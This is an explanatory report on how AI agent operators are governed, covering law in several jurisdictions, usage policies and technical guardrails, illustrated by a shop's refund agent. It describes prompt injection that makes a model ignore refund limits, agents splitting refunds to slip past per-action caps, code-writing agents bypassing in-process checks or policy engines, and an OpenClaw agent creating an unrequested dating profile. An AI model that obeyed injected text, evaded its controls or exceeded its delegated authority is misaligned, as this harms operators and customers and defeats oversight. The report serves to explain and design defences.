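# Governing autonomous agent platforms: rules, guardrails and accountability for operators

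## What is an agent platform, and who is its operator?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. An agent platform is the software and service on which people build agents, connect them to tools and run them. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that puts it to work and sets its goal and permissions. Operators now use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, write code, book travel and run private errands, and they rarely watch each step. Governing agents therefore largely means governing operators, by setting what they may delegate to an agent and who is accountable when the agent exceeds that authority.

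The word "agent" has no settled legal definition. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, notes that people use the term loosely for different things, though it considers the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence) broad enough to cover agents. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, also finds no consensus in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It instead lists some common features: agents plan, decide and act with a degree of independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

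### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot pay anyone or open a file, so a second program surrounds it and does those things. Engineers call the exchange between the two the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a finished reply or a request for a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting another tool call.

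For example, a shop runs an agent for refunds, and a customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived cracked. The model first outputs a request for the order record. The program fetches the record (one kettle, $45, delivered on Tuesday) and adds it to the prompt. The model then outputs a request for a $45 refund, which the program sends to the payment system. The program adds the confirmation to the prompt, and in the third round the model writes a polite note to the customer.

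The model only proposes actions, and other software carries them out, so a check can still stop a payment after the model has proposed it. The instructions, by contrast, are only text in the prompt. Codex ranks that text by where it came from, with messages from the system and the developer above those from the user. Some of it describes permissions, such as which folders the agent may write to and when to ask before running a command. Codex also has a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what a command can reach, but Bolin points out that it covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools from elsewhere must enforce their own limits, so an operator who plugs them in also depends on their suppliers to set those limits carefully.

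An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message, enough to fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. Before that happens, Codex replaces the accumulated record with a shorter version, so late in a long job the model may have only a condensed record of the early steps. The agent's closing message is also a poor guide to what happened, because a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed on someone's machine, and a refund agent's is the money it paid out.

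How much damage an agent could do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent can choose its own route to the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved (the AI Agent Index, a public database of deployed agents, grades its entries on this). An operator can increase one without the other. A software agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. If it can edit files and browse the web but needs a person to approve each step, it has a larger action-space and less autonomy. Agents that control an ordinary computer and browser have the widest action-space, since they can click and type to do almost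 anything a person could do there.

### Who controls what

Five parties come up again and again, and the refund agent is a convenient place to find them.

| Party | At the shop | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | The model's training, and the terms on which others may use it |
| Agent platform | The supplier of the software that runs the loop | The tools on offer, the default permissions, the records available afterwards |
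| Operator | The shop | The agent's goal, instructions, tools and permissions, and whether it runs at all |
| User | The customer who writes in | The request, and whatever information comes with it |
| Third party | For instance, another customer whose order data the agent can read | Usually nothing |

One more role is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. When a customer types to a shop's agent, the principal is still the shop. With a personal assistant, one person is often the operator, user and principal.

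The roles in the table can overlap or be divided further. OpenAI trains models and also builds Codex, so it fills the top two rows. In its 2026 revision, IMDA separated companies that provide a platform from those that build a finished system or app on top of it. An operator may buy from the builder and never deal with the platform provider. IMDA treats this as a risk factor in its own right, because a shop that rents its agent from a vendor may hold the permissions but have little view of how the agent works or where its data goes.

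"Operator" also means something different in European law. In the AI Act's list of definitions, the European Commission's *Article 3*, it covers six roles: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that such a broad term lets legislators write common provisions for everybody and still vary the duties by role. The Act calls the party that puts an agent to work a deployer, meaning a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity. The shop is therefore a deployer, and it may also be a provider if it had the agent developed and put it into service under its own name. Customers and bystanders have neither role. Austria's communications regulator, RTR, notes in *Actors*, its guide to these roles, that users and affected persons are not actors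 in the Act's sense. OpenAI added to the confusion by naming a browser agent Operator, one of the products that AI Frontiers discussed in *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025).

### The principal-agent problem

Delegating a task creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, where the principal is the person who hands over the task and the agent, in this older sense of the word, is whoever carries it out. The agent knows things about the work that the principal mostly doesn't. A car owner, for example, cannot tell whether the mechanic really had to replace the pump. Inspection, pay that depends on results, and narrow terms of reference are partial remedies, and all have drawbacks. The same gap in knowledge exists with an AI agent, since the shop sees money leave its account but does not read every conversation behind it. The cause of the problem may differ, though. A mechanic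 might pad the bill out of self-interest, whereas an AI agent can go wrong because the model misread the request or because its operator gave it a goal that encourages the wrong behaviour. IMDA imagines a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent in the same company, assigned to protect revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold. Pay also has no obvious influence on software. The nearest equivalent is probably reward during training, which the model developer controls, so the operator has to rely on inspection and narrow terms of reference.

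### The refund example

The imaginary shop allows its agent to pay up to $200 per refund. A customer who is owed nothing asks for $540, and the agent pays it as three refunds of $180.

### OpenClaw and the dating profile

An operator can be an individual rather than a business. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run themselves. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built it to help organise his own digital life and released it in November 2025. *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report published in The Star, explains that people download the software, connect it to a model such as the one behind ChatGPT, and give it orders over WhatsApp or Telegram as if texting a colleague.

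OpenClaw spread fast. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the project would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI just bet on OpenClaw by hiring its developer, Peter Steinberger* (2026). By July the OpenClaw Foundation was a registered American non-profit with the slogan "Your agent, your machine, your rules". It reported 4.5 million new "claws", or installations, a week. The figure is better treated as a sign of scale than as a count of operators, because the foundation did not explain how it arrived at it and new installations don't show how many people keep using the software.

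The slogan is a fair description of the design. A company supplies the model, but the loop runs on a machine that the individual controls, and no platform vendor needs to be there to monitor it. According to the *Security trust model* in OpenClaw's documentation, the agent can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use network services and, given access to a messaging channel, send messages to anyone. In the standard set-up, with one trusted operator, commands on the host machine run without an approval prompt by default, which the developers describe as intentional. They also warn that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its operator has delegated to it, and that most failures are simple cases in which someone messaged the bot "and the bot did what they asked."

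All the security guidance assumes OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted operator, or at most for a team whose members trust each other. This assumption is sensible for keeping strangers out, but it helps less when the operator gives a vague order.

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an online forum where agents post and comment and people are supposed only to read. People found ways to post anyway, and it is disputed how many of the most striking posts came from agents acting alone. Programmers then built MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and the company Nectar AI made its own version.

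Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, signed up for OpenClaw because he wanted an assistant. He told AFP that he "wanted to explore its capabilities", and he instructed his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. The agent created a MoltMatch profile for him and began to screen potential dates. It described Luo as someone who would build you a custom AI tool because you had mentioned a problem, then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights. Luo, who had no matches when the story appeared, said he was looking for love but that the profile didn't show who he was.

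It is unclear whether the agent exceeded its instructions. Luo never asked for a dating profile, but his phrase "other platforms" was broad enough to include MoltMatch, a platform for agents like his. By his account, the only one available, a loose instruction and broad powers were enough for the agent to create the profile, without any malfunction or attack.

June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, told AFP that she had no AI agent and did not use dating apps, but her photographs appeared on the third "most wanted" profile on Nectar AI's site, under the name June Wu, with nine matches. It is uncertain who put them there. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw, but an AI system wrote that summary. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic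 University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account on X that used her pictures, and he pointed out that agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip. Chun's explanation seems likelier, though Nectar AI and X did not answer AFP's questions. Liability may depend on whether an agent misbehaved because of bad design or because its user told it to, a question that David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised about agents in general.

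A business can spread the work of being an operator across its staff, while Luo had no one to share it with. Dayos, a Singapore automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored every type of request for how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes fixes for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits a cross-section of the automated decisions every two weeks. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw is aimed at organisations like this. IMDA recommends that they train staff, give the agent its own credentials, test the restrictions by attempting things they should block, and keep the default version of the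 software away from financial transactions.

European law would not have required him to do it either, even if he had lived in Europe. A student in Vienna who set up an agent for the same private reasons would be its operator in practice but not a deployer under the AI Act, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal non-professional use. Article 2 of the Act, in the July 2026 text on Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also excludes the obligations of private individuals whose use of an AI system is purely personal.

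## What rules already bind operators?

A business has no such exemption. The law that covered its refunds, loans and advertising still applies when an agent does the work, and regulators in several countries spent much of 2026 explaining how. Most of what they published is guidance, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But the statutes behind the guidance are binding, as is the contract the operator accepted to use the model.

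### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI act, and its rules for agents come from older law, as interpreted by four regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the Information Commission's Office covers data protection, and Ofcom covers communications and online safety. The four work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) and published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on 30 October 2026. It explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of an individual, and creates no duties of its own. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, summarises it as saying that the law still applies to AI agents, not least to the companies that offer them to consumers.

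On 16 November the same four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their joint work and on what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. The regulators also complained that, although some firms had come to them early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators." The letter doesn't bind anyone either, and its warning is aimed more at companies launching products such as Meta's Muse than at a shop that rents an agent. Loosemore thought the regulators had at least set out a position, which the government had not done for agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf.

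The most useful British advice for an ordinary business is the CMA's earlier *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March. Its central principle is that a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law it interprets is, and breaking that law can lead to fines.

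The CMA breaks the principle down into practical steps. A business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions, and should not exaggerate what the AI can do. Before launch, it should work out what data and prompts the agent needs to respect customers' rights, then test the agent or check that the supplier has done so. After launch, it should monitor the agent and fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or vulnerable people.

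One of the CMA's worked examples is a refund agent, which fits the imaginary shop. Suppose the shop sells online to customers in Britain. Under regulations from 2013, a customer who changes their mind has 14 days from delivery to cancel. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a customer whose goods are faulty has 30 days to reject them and get a full refund. Suppose the owner of the cracked kettle writes in on day 20. If the agent applies the 14-day limit to every request, it refuses a refund that the law requires, and the shop is in breach just as if a clerk had made the mistake. The CMA tells businesses to look for this kind of error by checking that decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. The agent also has to honour any more generous returns policy in the shop's own terms, because the customer has a contractual right to it.

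Consumer law, however, has nothing to correct in the three $180 refunds. The shop paid $540 to a customer it owed nothing, so the customer has no complaint. The $200 limit was the shop's own rule, made for its own protection. Much of what an operator wants from an agent is likewise not required by law, so the operator has to enforce it without help.

The CMA is less clear about how closely the shop must watch the agent. It says there should be "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent decides correctly, which sounds like approval of each decision. In the refund example, though, it asks only that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. Regular review is the more plausible reading for a business with hundreds of refunds a day, but the CMA doesn't say how many exchanges to review or how often.

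### Financial firms

Banks, insurers and other firms that need the FCA's permission to trade face stricter rules. The Consumer Duty requires them to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm, give them the information they need and help them pursue their financial objectives. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for parts of the business. Neither set of rules was written with agents in mind, and the FCA does not plan to add any for AI. It prefers to hold firms responsible for outcomes and let them choose how to achieve them.

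Firms liked this in principle, but the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), reports that they struggled to see how the existing framework applied to AI in new and untested situations. A parliamentary committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026, and in response the regulator published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. It collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. According to LawFuel, it concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep running when something breaks. Latham advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to produce evidence. So the examples are advisory, but a firm that departs from them should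 expect to explain why.

The FCA addressed agents separately on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is aimed at regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The regulator is worried that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). An operator needs no permission for a chatbot that explains what a loan is, but may need it for an agent that arranges one.

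Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator expects regulated firms and their senior managers to stay responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, its risks, and the controls that would manage those risks both in real time and under stress. Technology companies should look at what their agents do, since calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Activities that may need it include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. The authorisation requirement is already binding, and offering such a service without authorisation can be unlawful.

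The shop's ordinary refunds for its own goods are unlikely to bring it under financial regulation. If it later lets the same agent arrange loans for customers who can't afford a purchase, it must check whether it is now credit broking. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that a product which at first only presents information can acquire functions that bring it within regulation, so a company may need to repeat its assessment each time it extends the product.

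The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use agents, such as a bank customer who sends one to move money. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and where the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they take on if they do. Business Quarter adds that the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to delegate authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent operate within preset limits. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 30 November 2026) reported the regulator's view that agents need clear limits if consumers are to be safe.

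A group of banks had raised the same problem two months earlier. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports their warning that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that their use was in danger of outpacing consumer protections and industry standards. Banks have an interest in who pays for fraud, so the warning is partly a negotiating position. But a bank that receives a payment order from an agent still has to decide whether the customer authorised it, and the FCA has largely left that decision to the bank.

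### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a general law, but its main duties for deployers cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. Annex III lists most of these systems by purpose, including hiring, judging creditworthiness, grading students and deciding who gets public benefits.

Article 26 requires the deployer of such a system to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that use presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must tell workers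 before using such a system on them, and a deployer whose Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system.

All of this will be legally binding and enforceable by fines. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Article 5 of the Act has applied since February 2025. It bans both providers and deployers from certain practices, such as using AI to exploit someone's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

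The Act requires very little of the shop that uses the refund agent. Deciding whether to refund a kettle is not on the Annex III list, so the shop would have none of the Article 26 duties, even after December 2027. The Act would not require it to keep the agent's logs for six months or appoint a trained overseer. The provider must design the agent so that customers know it is an AI, but a shop that rents its agent from a vendor is not the provider.

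The shop's legal position changes if it has the agent judge customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay in instalments. Article 25 treats a deployer as a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The deployer then takes on the provider's much heavier duties, including risk management and technical documentation. A shop could make such a change by editing a paragraph of instructions and connecting one more tool, so its staff may not think of it as building a new AI system.

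The British and European approaches therefore produce nearly opposite results for the same agent. British consumer law covers every refund, however small, and has little to say about method. The AI Act is detailed about method and leaves ordinary refunds alone. (European consumer law would still protect the buyer of the cracked kettle, of course. The Act adds to that law and does not replace it.)

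### Singapore, China and the United States

Singapore's IMDA framework, which the first section used to describe agents, is voluntary guidance, although an organisation that follows it remains subject to Singapore's ordinary law. The framework has four parts. First, the organisation should assess the risks in advance and limit them by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and permissions. Second, it should make particular people accountable and decide when a person must approve an action, for example before an irreversible payment. Third, it should apply technical controls by testing the agent before launch, releasing it gradually and monitoring it afterwards. Fourth, users should know what the agent can do and how to use it responsibly.

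IMDA's advice is more practical for an operator than the British or European rules because it starts from what makes agents different, which is their tools and their freedom to choose how to complete a task. A shop that followed it would probably have asked before launch whether the agent could pay the same customer twice. But the advice is voluntary, and it gains force mainly when others adopt it, for example when a large customer writes it into a purchasing contract.

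China's best-known measure on agents in 2026 was blunter. In March the authorities, citing security, warned government bodies, state-owned companies and large banks against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Whatever its legal form, such a warning is binding in practice for the people who work there. It mainly governs whether they use an agent rather than how, and it doesn't apply to private companies or programmers at home. It is also easy to follow and check, unlike a duty to monitor appropriately.

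In the United States, the broadest rule is the long-standing federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, concluded in October 2026 that liability under this ban extends to the actions of a company's autonomous agents. Two years earlier Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had objected when the agency penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that punishing a developer because third parties might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers. That argument gives much less protection to an operator whose own agent deceives its customers than to a toolmaker.

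Several states have gone further, and their laws bind.

- **Utah:** A business must disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. It cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by pointing out that the AI made the statement or took the action.
- **California:** From January 2027, privacy regulations will require many businesses to give notice, and in many cases a way to opt out, before they use automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or health care. A separate law already prevents anyone who used an AI system from pleading that it caused the harm autonomously.
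- **Texas:** A law in force since January 2026 prohibits deploying AI with the intent to do certain harms, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Since it turns on intent, it would rarely catch an operator who was merely careless.
- **Colorado:** Legislators passed a wider act on high-risk systems in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 before it had taken effect.

None of these would say much about a kettle either, apart from the ban on blaming the AI.

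### What the contract adds

An operator who uses a commercial model has also agreed to its developer's usage policy. These policies get less attention than legislation, but they are contractually binding and apply across borders, and a developer can cut off the access of an operator who breaks them.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, education, insurance, credit, medicine and law. Anthropic's September 2025 policy has a similar list for uses that affect consumers directly. If an operator uses the model to give advice or make decisions in one of those fields, a qualified professional must review the output before it is final, and the operator must disclose that AI is involved. Any chatbot or agent that deals with the public must also identify itself as AI.

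These contracts require human oversight sooner than the AI Act does. An employer in Paris that screens job applicants with an agent has no duty under Article 26 to provide human oversight until December 2027, but under either policy it already needs a person to review the decisions. But the operator makes this promise to the model developer, so a rejected applicant usually has no right to enforce it and may never learn which model was involved.

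Contracts also bind private operators such as Jack Luo, whom the legislation does not cover. If he connected OpenClaw to a commercial model, he accepted the provider's terms when he opened the account. The exception is someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. Many such models come with a licence that restricts their use, but no company sees the requests sent to them.

Model developers can also influence operators in a second way, by training the model to give different weight to different people's instructions. OpenAI describes its approach in its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, the company's own rules came first, then the instructions of the business building on the model, which OpenAI calls the developer, and then the user's. Text the model read during a task, such as a web page or an attached file, had no authority by default. So if a customer's attachment contained the sentence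 "approve all refunds", the model was meant to treat it as information rather than as an instruction.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a comparable order, with Anthropic first, then operators, then users. It compares the operator to a relatively trusted employer, whose instructions the model should follow without being given reasons, as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have some. Operators may restrict what the model does for users, but they may not turn it against those users. Whatever the operator has written, the model should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, not deceive them in ways that damage their interests, not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and refuse to take part in clearly illegal acts against them, including breaches of consumer protection law.

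At the shop, this means the operator can tell the agent to discuss only refunds, and the agent should comply even if a customer wants help with a recipe. If the shop instructs it to tell people with faulty goods that they have no right to a refund, a Claude model should refuse. A human clerk given that order might also refuse, or might comply to keep the job.

These rankings describe how a company hopes its model will behave, and training achieves that imperfectly. They are not law and do not bind the operator. In the $540 case, a ranking can help the shop only if the model notices that the three refunds, though permitted individually, add up to one that is forbidden.

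### Is existing law enough?

British policy assumes that existing rules are mostly sufficient. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on the government's website, backs technology-neutral rules over new regimes for AI, and identifies the main difficulty as whether firms can find and apply existing guidance. The trade body UK Finance (2025) asked regulators not to introduce further rules prematurely and to address only specific points of genuine uncertainty. There is a good argument for this position, although an industry can be expected to take it. A duty to refund a faulty kettle is the same whether a clerk, a web form or an agent handles the request, so it needs no definition of an agent and will not go out of date when agents change. The AI Act instead created rules specific to AI, and the EU had to postpone the Act's central duties before they applied.

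The reply is that lawmakers had people in mind, or software that stays as it was when someone bought it.

The CMA's comparison of an agent with an employee settles who is responsible, but it is less useful as a guide to supervision. A clerk asked to pay the same customer a third time may become suspicious, can explain the decision afterwards and could be fired for a mistake. An agent may repeat one misreading of the returns policy in a thousand conversations before anyone checks. The four British regulators seem to accept part of this. In a March 2026 paper they agreed that existing regimes cover agents, but Financial Institutions News notes their concern that agents might become black boxes, and that the lack of transparency could make it hard to comply with consumer, contract and data protection law. Some laws also depend on a person's state of mind. Zweifel-Keegan doubts that criminal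 hacking laws reach as far as consumer protection does when an agent acts autonomously. Hacking offences generally require intent to break in, which an operator may not have had if its agent found its own way past a login page.

The AI Act's risk categories and the FCA's boundary also assume fixed software, because both depend on what a system is for. That test suits a credit-scoring program, but a general-purpose agent's purpose changes with its operator's requests, and it may enter one or more regulated activities halfway through a task. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of the same March paper, describes agents that trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law simultaneously, exposing gaps that regulation by sector was not designed to address.

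The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, launched in January 2026, gives the reply some support. Freshfields (2026) reports that the review found the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime and the boundary of regulation would come under increasing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. The review recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of the existing framework. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will re-examine the boundary within three to six months, while the Duty and the Regime stay as they are, probably with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

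The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Under existing law, a business that uses an agent is responsible for what it does and cannot excuse itself by saying the software acted alone. The law is much less clear about how much checking is enough. This hardly matters for refunds, because the right answer to each request is known and a mistake costs little to reverse. It is harder for a bank to decide whether to follow instructions from a stranger's agent, because the rules on consent were developed for customers who personally agree. Guidance could fill that gap without a new statute if regulators are willing to be specific.

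It would not help with private operators, whom most of these rules do not cover. It also does not require an agent to be loyal to the person it acts for, as a bill proposed by Senator Mark Warner in the United States would. The bill, described in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make autonomous agents operate like fiduciaries, such as trustees, who are legally required to put another person's interests before their own.

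## How is a written rule turned into a limit on an agent's actions?

A rule for an agent can be placed in any of five places: the model's training, the operator's instructions, a classifier that reads inputs and outputs, the agent's tool permissions, or a policy engine, which is a program outside the model that checks each proposed action against written rules. All five are called guardrails, meaning technical measures meant to keep an agent's actions within limits. They differ in what information a rule can use and in whether the model can disregard the rule.

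### Five places for a rule

Training suits broad standards that call for judgement. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives the example of a bank's rule that agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest. AWS assigns that rule to training, instructions and evaluations because it names no particular action that software could check. But the model developer trains the model for all its customers, so a shop can't normally use training to set a $200 limit. A trained rule also depends on the model's own judgement, so if the model concludes that a third refund is fair, training provides no second check.

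An operator can include any rule that fits into a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never refund one customer more than $200 in a day". To follow this rule, the model has to recognise that it applies, find the customer's earlier refunds in its prompt and add them up. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that instructions make forbidden actions less likely but cannot stop one that the model proposes anyway. The model may misread the rule, or a customer's message may contain text designed to make the model ignore it (prompt injection). Operators can expect some breaches, and researchers have measured how often models break such instructions.

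A classifier is a program, usually itself a model, that sorts or scores a piece of text. It can catch things that depend on meaning, such as abuse or personal data in an email, but it normally checks only one step at a time. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a filter can find a social security number in an email but cannot detect that the agent had read confidential deal data just before sending it. Each of the three $180 refund requests would also look ordinary on its own. The agent's model cannot overrule a classifier that runs elsewhere, although the classifier also makes mistakes. Many developers run these checks inside the agent's process, where an agent that can write code could in principle write code that skips them.

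Tool permissions determine which tools an agent has. They enforce a real limit, because an agent without an email tool cannot send email, whatever the model outputs. But an agent that may read a database and send email can also leak the database, and ordinary permissions cannot separate that from harmless uses of the same two tools. The shop has this problem with a single tool, because its refund agent must be able to pay refunds and can therefore pay the wrong people.

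A policy engine can also check the details of a proposed action, such as who is asking and for how much, and some engines factor in the agent's earlier actions. In the refund agent's loop, the engine sits between the model's request for a payment and the program that would carry it out. It blocks a forbidden refund no matter how many times the model proposes it. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of an engine that allows only one refund per order and never more than the purchase price. The shop could then calculate the most it might pay in refunds without knowing about the latest prompt injection.

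But the engine can check whether a kettle arrived cracked only if another system has recorded it. It also controls only the actions that pass through it. Kaptein and colleagues assume that the operator has built the system to route actions this way, since an agent that can run its own code might contact the payment system directly. OpenClaw's standard set-up lets the agent run any command on its owner's computer, which would leave many ways around the engine.

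### The three refunds

The shop's existing rule looks only at the refund in front of it:

```
when the agent requests refund(customer, amount):
    if amount > 200: block
    otherwise: allow
```

A path rule depends on what the agent has already done as well as on the action it now proposes. The shop could set a daily total for each customer:

```
when the agent requests refund(customer, amount):
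    earlier = today's total of allowed refunds to this customer
    if earlier + amount > 200: block
    otherwise: add amount to today's total, then allow
```

The same three requests produce different results under the two rules.

| Request | Amount | Limit per refund | Earlier total today | Total if allowed | Daily limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $180 | Allow | $0 | $180 | Allow |
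| Second | $180 | Allow | $180 | $360 | Block |
| Third | $180 | Allow | $180 | $360 | Block |

The shop pays $540 under the first rule and $180 under the second. The customer had no right to the $180 either, but the shop still pays it because the path rule caps the loss without checking the claim. If this customer had bought only a $45 kettle, Brooker's two conditions would have done better, limiting the loss to $45.

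Two details in the pseudocode affect which refunds pass. First, the total includes only refunds that the engine allowed. If it also included blocked ones, the customer's total would be $360 after the second request, and a genuine $15 claim that afternoon would fail. Second, the rule adds each amount to the total before the payment goes through. If it added only completed payments and the agent sent all three requests at once, each check would use an earlier total of zero, and all three refunds would pass.

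AWS described the same problem when it released a language for path rules. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts an example in which three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 get past a $5,000 cap because the rule adds up completed transfers. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requests instead, blocks the third transfer. Privy, whose policy engine checks requests to sign transactions, warns its customers that its running totals update only after a signature, so several simultaneous requests may all pass. It recommends these totals for limiting disasters such as a runaway script, and suggests combining them with lower limits on each transaction.

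The customer's identity also has to come from a source the model cannot alter, such as the login. If the model fills in the name, an injected message could make it spread the refunds over three names and keep every total below $200.

### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues generalise this into a formal account. All three work at Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Their paper gives definitions and examples but no experimental results.

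They start from the execution path, the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. Each step has a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to a language model (whose output may vary between runs), a call to an ordinary tool, or a delegation to another agent, which then produces its own path. In the kettle case, the path begins with a model call, followed by the order lookup, a second model call and the refund.

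A policy is a function that scores the next action before it happens:

```
policy(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

- **A** is the agent, with whatever details the organisation has registered, such as its owner and purpose.
- **P** is the partial path, meaning the steps the agent has completed so far.
- **s\*** is the proposed action, including its type and input. It has no output yet.
- **Σ** is the shared state, which holds relevant facts that a single agent's path may not contain.

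The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1. The shop's daily limit returns 1 for a refund that would take the customer's total for the day above $200, and 0 for any other action.

If the customer makes all three requests in one conversation, P contains everything needed to apply this rule. If the customer opens three chats and a separate run of the agent handles each, every path contains one refund that is acceptable on its own, and only Σ can supply the total. Kaptein and colleagues give a more serious example from a bank that must keep its advisers and traders apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then passes a task to a trading agent. Each agent acts within its own permissions, but together they breach the barrier between advisers and traders, and a check on either path alone could miss it.

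They require a policy to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same score, so an auditor can reproduce a decision from the recorded inputs. The engine can usually keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole path each time. For the shop's rule, it needs only one number per customer.

When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores into one:

```
v = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)
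```

Kaptein and colleagues interpret the combined score v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. This is strictly correct only if the violations are independent, which they often won't be when rules overlap. They also acknowledge a drawback of the formula, that many low scores can together block an action. For example, ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65.

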